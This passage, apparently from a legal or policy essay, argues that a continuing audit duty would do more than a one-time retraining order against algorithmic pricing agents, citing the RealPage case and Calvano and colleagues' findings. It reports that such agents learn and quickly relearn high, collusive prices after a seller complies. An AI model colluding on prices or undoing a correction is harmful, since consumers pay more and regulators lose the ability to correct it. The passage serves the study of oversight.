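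Pricing agents can change faster than any of these procedures. Agents that reprice every five minutes would go through more than 180,000 rounds in the 21 months that the RealPage case took. Calvano and colleagues' newly matched agents needed far fewer rounds to return to high prices. By the time an order arrived, the agent in the complaint might no longer exist, and a new one could relearn the high price after the seller had complied. A continuing duty to pass an audit would therefore do more than an order to retrain once, and it would also apply to every later agent the seller installed.
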